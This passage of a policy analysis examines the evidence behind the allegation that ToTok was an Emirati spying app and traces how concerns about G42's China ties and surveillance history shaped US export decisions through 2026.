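Wardle examined what left the phone and Marczak examined who had registered the companies, but neither could see what happened to the data on the servers. The claim that Emirati intelligence used the data comes from officials describing a classified assessment. Wardle showed that this was technically plausible and Marczak identified people with a motive, but all of the public evidence is also consistent with a commercial app that had the same owners and permissions.

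The claim that Pax AI held the data also comes from a classified source. In December 2019 the Times had only linked the firm to ToTok. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, the Times reported in November 2023 that a 2019 American intelligence assessment said Pax AI held the collected data. This may be the same assessment that officials had described four years earlier, in which case the two articles do not independently confirm each other. If the claim is right, it matters more than G42's shareholding, because an investor may never see users' data, whereas Pax AI, a firm under Xiao, would have stored it. Pax AI does not appear in the traffic that Wardle described, but a firm could store copies of the data without any phone contacting it.

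| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| ToTok uploaded contacts and sent exact coordinates | Code and traffic: Wardle |
| ToTok reused YeeCall's code | Code: Wardle |
| G42 was ToTok's registered shareholder | Company records: Associated Press |
| Associates of Sheikh Tahnoon directed the companies | Company records, plus Marczak's identification of the directors |
| Breej was a front for DarkMatter | The Times' technical analysis and interviews |
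| The government used ToTok to spy on users | Classified assessment |
| Pax AI held the data | Classified assessment |

Later accounts often state the last two claims, or stronger versions of them, as settled fact. Freedom House wrote in 2020 that ToTok "was found out to be" a spying app. The Wire China wrote that Xiao and G42 were involved in creating it. The filings and the app's first name support this for G42, but not for Xiao personally. The Daily Caller News Foundation summarized the 2023 Times article as saying that Xiao managed a company that helped oversee ToTok. Senate Banking Democrats, citing the same article in 2026, wrote that he had run the app himself, but offered no new evidence.

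## How the history entered US policy on G42

American agencies began to look more closely at G42 and Peng Xiao around 2020, soon after the ToTok allegations, but the immediate reason seems to have been a planned sale of F-35 fighter jets. The first Trump administration agreed that year to sell the jets to the UAE as an incentive to normalise relations with Israel, though the sale never went through. Officials wanted to keep the jet's technology away from American adversaries, and they worried that Huawei supplied much of the UAE's technology infrastructure. Mazzetti and Wong's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023), the New York Times article that revealed the government's later pressure on G42, attributes the closer look to the company's prominence in Emirati technology.

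Also in 2020, the UAE donated Covid-19 tests to Nevada. The tests came from BGI Genomics, a Chinese company working with G42. American officials warned the state not to distribute the tests, fearing that the Chinese government was using them to collect Americans' genetic information.

### The warnings of 2023

When Sheikh Tahnoon visited the White House in June 2023, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought up G42. American officials believed the company was hiding how much work it did with China. William Burns, the CIA director, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, discussed the matter with the Emiratis on separate trips to Abu Dhabi that year. According to a dozen people familiar with the talks, the administration pressed G42 to cut its ties to Chinese companies and raised the possibility of sanctions.

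Intelligence agencies had warned that G42, which had built its underlying infrastructure with help from Huawei and other Chinese companies, might pass American technology to China. They also warned that its dealings with Chinese firms might put the genetic data of millions of people, including Americans, into the Chinese government's hands. Mazzetti and Wong reported no confirmed transfer of technology or genetic data, and noted that spies find it hard to tell an ordinary commercial tie to China from a link to its military or intelligence services.

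The CIA also wrote a classified profile of Xiao. Its conclusions are unknown, so it shows only that the agency considered him worth studying.

Several of Xiao's past partnerships with Sheikh Tahnoon had alarmed the agencies, according to the article, which goes on to describe ToTok, Pax AI and Pegasus's agreement with Huawei. The agencies also scrutinised G42's subsidiary Presight, which sells surveillance technology to police forces. Officials pointed out that some of its software was nearly identical to products popular with the Chinese police, a complaint in which concerns about surveillance and China are hard to separate.

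On the record, the government spoke only about China. Kathleen Waters, a spokeswoman for the National Security Council, declined to discuss G42 but described "strong concerns about the P.R.C. seeking military and intelligence advantages" through American technology and data. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, said the company complied with American rules and was already moving away from a supplier of Chinese hardware.

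Xiao replied two days later at the Fortune conference in Abu Dhabi. He said that G42 kept its partners' data safe, but acknowledged that a company loses control of data or models once they reach its customers, according to The Decoder's *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*. G42's customers include the Emirati government.

### Gallagher's letter

On 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Raimondo to consider G42 and thirteen affiliates for the Entity List. He wanted a written explanation by 2 February for any company she decided to leave off.

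Gallagher mainly argued that American technology could be diverted to G42's Chinese affiliates through its business with Microsoft, Dell and OpenAI. He added that G42 could help BGI analyse genetic data it had collected from Americans, and that Huawei might use G42 to get advanced hardware and cloud computing that export controls denied it.

Gallagher also raised a risk to American universities, but his reasoning there is much weaker. G42 had signed a research agreement with Petuum, a company with roots at Carnegie Mellon University. Tencent, a Chinese company that ran laboratories with Huawei, was an early investor in Petuum. Petuum's founder, Eric Xing, also held a leadership post alongside Xiao at the university MBZUAI. Gallagher requested only an investigation, which these connections might justify, but none of them is evidence that anyone passed on controlled research.

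Near the start of the letter, Gallagher wrote that Xiao's network supported the Chinese military and human rights abuses, and gave Pegasus and DarkMatter as his first example. He said DarkMatter's tools could be used against dissidents, journalists, politicians and American companies, and mentioned the fines on its former American staff. The example doesn't fit the claim well, because an Emirati company that spies on Emirati dissidents may be abusing human rights but isn't helping the Chinese military by doing so. The only link to China that Gallagher offered at this point was Pegasus's Beijing subsidiary.

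He did not mention ToTok, but his list included, without explanation, the Beijing company behind YeeCall, whose code ToTok reused. Seven of the thirteen affiliates have DarkMatter, Pegasus or YeeCall in their names. The other six are G42 Shanghai Investment, Beijing Qingzi, Presight AI, Hayat Biotech, the 3D printing company HeyGears and the Inception Institute of Artificial Intelligence.

The committee publicised the letter on 9 January with a summary, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024). All the summary's points concern China, and it does not mention DarkMatter, so the committee probably did not consider the spyware history its best argument.

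### The Chinese companies called DarkMatter

Five of the seven names belong to DarkMatter companies in Guangzhou, Hong Kong, Beijing, Shenzhen and Chengdu. Gallagher treated them as part of the Emirati group but named no shareholder or parent company for any of them, and there is reason to suspect a mix-up.

Gallagher called Song-Chun Zhu one of DarkMatter's lead AI research collaborators. Zhu is a computer scientist who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded a state-backed AI institute in Beijing. He also had a company with a name similar to DarkMatter's, and Gallagher may have confused the two, since the role he described fits Zhu's own firm better than an Abu Dhabi surveillance contractor. The Wire China searched Chinese corporate records for subsidiaries of G42 and Pegasus and named no Chinese DarkMatter company among them.

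The five companies could still be Emirati-owned, because the Chinese research centre that al-Bannai mentioned in 2018 would have needed a local company. Shareholder records would show who owned them, but no one has produced any. The committee may well have treated two unrelated businesses as one. If it did, only two of the eight remaining affiliates, Pegasus Technology Beijing and YeeCall, come from the surveillance history.

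Gallagher did not name DarkMatter's Abu Dhabi company as a candidate for the list, regardless of who owns the five companies he did name. A listing does not automatically cover related companies, so the Commerce Department could have granted his whole request without restricting the firm that Reuters had tied to Project Raven.

### G42's break with Chinese suppliers

By the time Gallagher wrote, G42 had announced that it would phase out Huawei hardware, including servers and other data centre equipment. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao told the Financial Times in December 2023 (Confino, 2023). Al Kaissi had told the Times that in late 2022 G42 began talking to Microsoft about replacing its infrastructure, which would put the first steps months before Sullivan's conversation with Sheikh Tahnoon.

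The company's Chinese investments, including its fund's ByteDance shares, were harder to dispose of. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, was taking over G42's China fund. Senate Banking Democrats later presented the transfer as an attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing. G42 could reply that it had separated from Chinese companies as Washington had asked. But transferring the shares to another Abu Dhabi investor separates G42 from them less clearly than a sale to an unrelated buyer would, particularly since the original concern was about the people behind G42 as well as the company.

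Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, and its president, Brad Smith, joined the board. The companies accepted a binding security agreement drawn up in consultation with the American and Emirati governments. G42 moved computing work onto Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Audits could in principle expose an Emirati surveillance programme as well as a Chinese tenant, depending on what Microsoft is allowed to inspect and whether it does so.

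### The CIA officer in Abu Dhabi

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA had sent a veteran officer, Jonny Gannon, to the UAE in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted with advanced American technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation* summarises the account. Gannon worked under diplomatic cover at the American embassy. He examined G42's security practices, its partners, its past connections with Chinese technology and surveillance businesses, and its leaders, including Xiao.

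Gannon then became a channel through which Emirati officials learned what Washington expected G42 to do before it could have sensitive technology. G42 replaced Chinese equipment and accepted new security requirements, which helped make Microsoft's investment possible. The operation reportedly eased suspicion of the company.

The account helps explain how G42 went from possible sanctions to a Microsoft partnership in less than a year. It also makes the trust G42 eventually gained a little less reassuring, because an officer who advises a company on how to pass an assessment has some stake in its passing, and a company can learn what the assessors want and still have something to hide. The report still counts in G42's favour, because the CIA had far better access to the company than its public critics did.

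### Chips, cryptocurrency and a deadline

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported a 2022 American intelligence assessment that G42 had passed technology to Huawei and that China then used it to improve its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. G42 called the allegation false and defamatory (Mattone, 2026, *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*). If the assessment was right, officials in 2023 were worried about something they believed had already happened. Senate Banking Democrats describe the material as "U.S. technology", but the article they cite has "UAE technology" in its headline. The difference matters because only American technology would normally fall under American export controls.

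President Trump's second administration nevertheless gave G42 much more access to advanced chips. The Biden administration had already agreed to sell the company some in 2024, after months of negotiating security terms, according to *Trump Administration Considers Large Chip Sale to Emirati A.I. Firm G42*. In May 2025 the US and the UAE reached a preliminary agreement allowing the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. In November the Commerce Department authorised the first large batch, 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about a third of G42's planned annual share.

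In return, G42 agreed to let the US government monitor its data centres. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the company would build a system for American officials to check that nobody was using its computers in breach of export rules.

At the same hearing, Democrats asked about Sheikh Tahnoon's links to World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Four days before Trump's inauguration, a company associated with him had bought a 49 per cent stake in it, reportedly for half a billion dollars, of which at least $187 million went to Trump family entities up front. Helberg rejected the suggestion of a trade, saying that the question assumed the UAE had obtained something it otherwise could not, whereas the United States wanted to export AI chips.

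Senate Banking Democrats returned to the purchase in their June 2026 minority report, which lists ten policy decisions favourable to the UAE since January 2025. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect a bargain but does not prove one. The senators' staff also brought up ToTok again, in a single sentence about Xiao's past, to make a business partner of the president's family look disreputable. None of the ten decisions concerns surveillance.

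In July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a group of countries with the most favourable treatment under its export rules. The terms are in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). Advanced chips bound for the UAE still need a licence unless everyone receiving or using them is on an approved list. BIS put three kinds of recipient on it:

| Recipient | Advanced chips without a licence | Military and other sensitive goods under a licence exception | Expiry |
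|---|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | Yes | Yes | None stated |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI | Yes | Yes | None stated |

BIS wrote that G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply for new approval, but did not define the phrase. Under a note to the list, their authorisation expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so G42 would need BIS to act even if it met the condition.

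The deadline gave G42 a strong reason to find American owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September, Bloomberg was reporting that executives had held exploratory discussions about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was a new US-based company. TNW, which summarised the Bloomberg report, said G42 had declined to comment and had made no final decision.

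### The dispute over access

Supporters of access argue that refusing the UAE American technology would push it towards China. The Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf*, a 2024 paper by Elizabeth Dent and Grant Rumley, warns that an overprotective policy could drive Gulf states to adversaries' markets. G42's past use of Huawei equipment in its data centres supports this argument. But Xiao weakened it in 2023 when he gave the American lead in AI as a reason for dropping his Chinese partners: "Frankly speaking, they're not leaders in this domain." If the Chinese alternative is that much worse, Washington can ask more of G42 before the company turns back to Chinese suppliers.

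The Trump administration's case rests more on the military alliance. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) justifies the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American operations, including Operation Epic Fury, part of the war with Iran. It also cites an Emirati promise to match investments in AI infrastructure with investments in the United States. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* notes that President Biden gave the UAE the defence status in 2024, and that India reached the same export group by the same route. These are good reasons to reward an ally, but they have little bearing on whether G42 is trustworthy.

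Supporters can cite Helberg, who told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, G42 had severed its China ties. Critics doubt that anyone can be sure. G42 could rent computing power to a Chinese customer without moving any chips out of Abu Dhabi, so inspectors who count hardware would miss it. The monitoring system addresses this danger directly, but its effectiveness depends largely on how well it identifies the real user behind an account.

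Critics also object to the terms on which the United States relaxed its controls. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it is unclear what the country received in return. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, called the decision corrupt. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), she wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it because BIS had also promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, the investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. MGX had used World Liberty Financial's digital currency for a $2 billion investment.

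Neither camp gives much attention to how Emirati agencies might use the chips. Searching millions of messages or faces takes computing power, and the chips could provide it whether or not G42 has cut its ties to Huawei.

### How often officials cite each concern

In the public statements and documents, officials cite China far more often than DarkMatter, Pegasus or ToTok:

| Statement or document | China | Surveillance history |
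|---|---|---|
| National Security Council spokeswoman, November 2023 | Yes | No |
| Gallagher's letter, January 2024 | Throughout | DarkMatter and Pegasus; not ToTok |
| The committee's summary, January 2024 | Throughout | No |
| Helberg's testimony, February 2026, as reported | Yes | No |
| Senate Banking minority report, June 2026 | Throughout | ToTok, in one sentence |
| BIS rule, July 2026 | Only diversion in general | No |

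Six items are a small sample, and the count excludes whatever officials said in private, where the surveillance history probably matters more. American intelligence had assessed by 2019 that ToTok was a spying tool, and in 2023 the Biden administration raised concerns about G42's leadership as well as its Chinese partners. Xiao's past may have been part of those concerns.

Washington's demands of G42 are better evidence than the count. The known ones were to remove Huawei equipment, leave Chinese partners, accept audits and monitoring and, eventually, become American. None of the published accounts mentions a demand to replace Xiao, disclose what became of ToTok's data or keep American chips away from Emirati intelligence. In its July 2026 rule, BIS instead approved Emirati government agencies as a class, with no stated exception for the intelligence services. Under a licence exception, those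 agencies may now receive some goods that BIS controls for "crime control" reasons, a category that covers police equipment.
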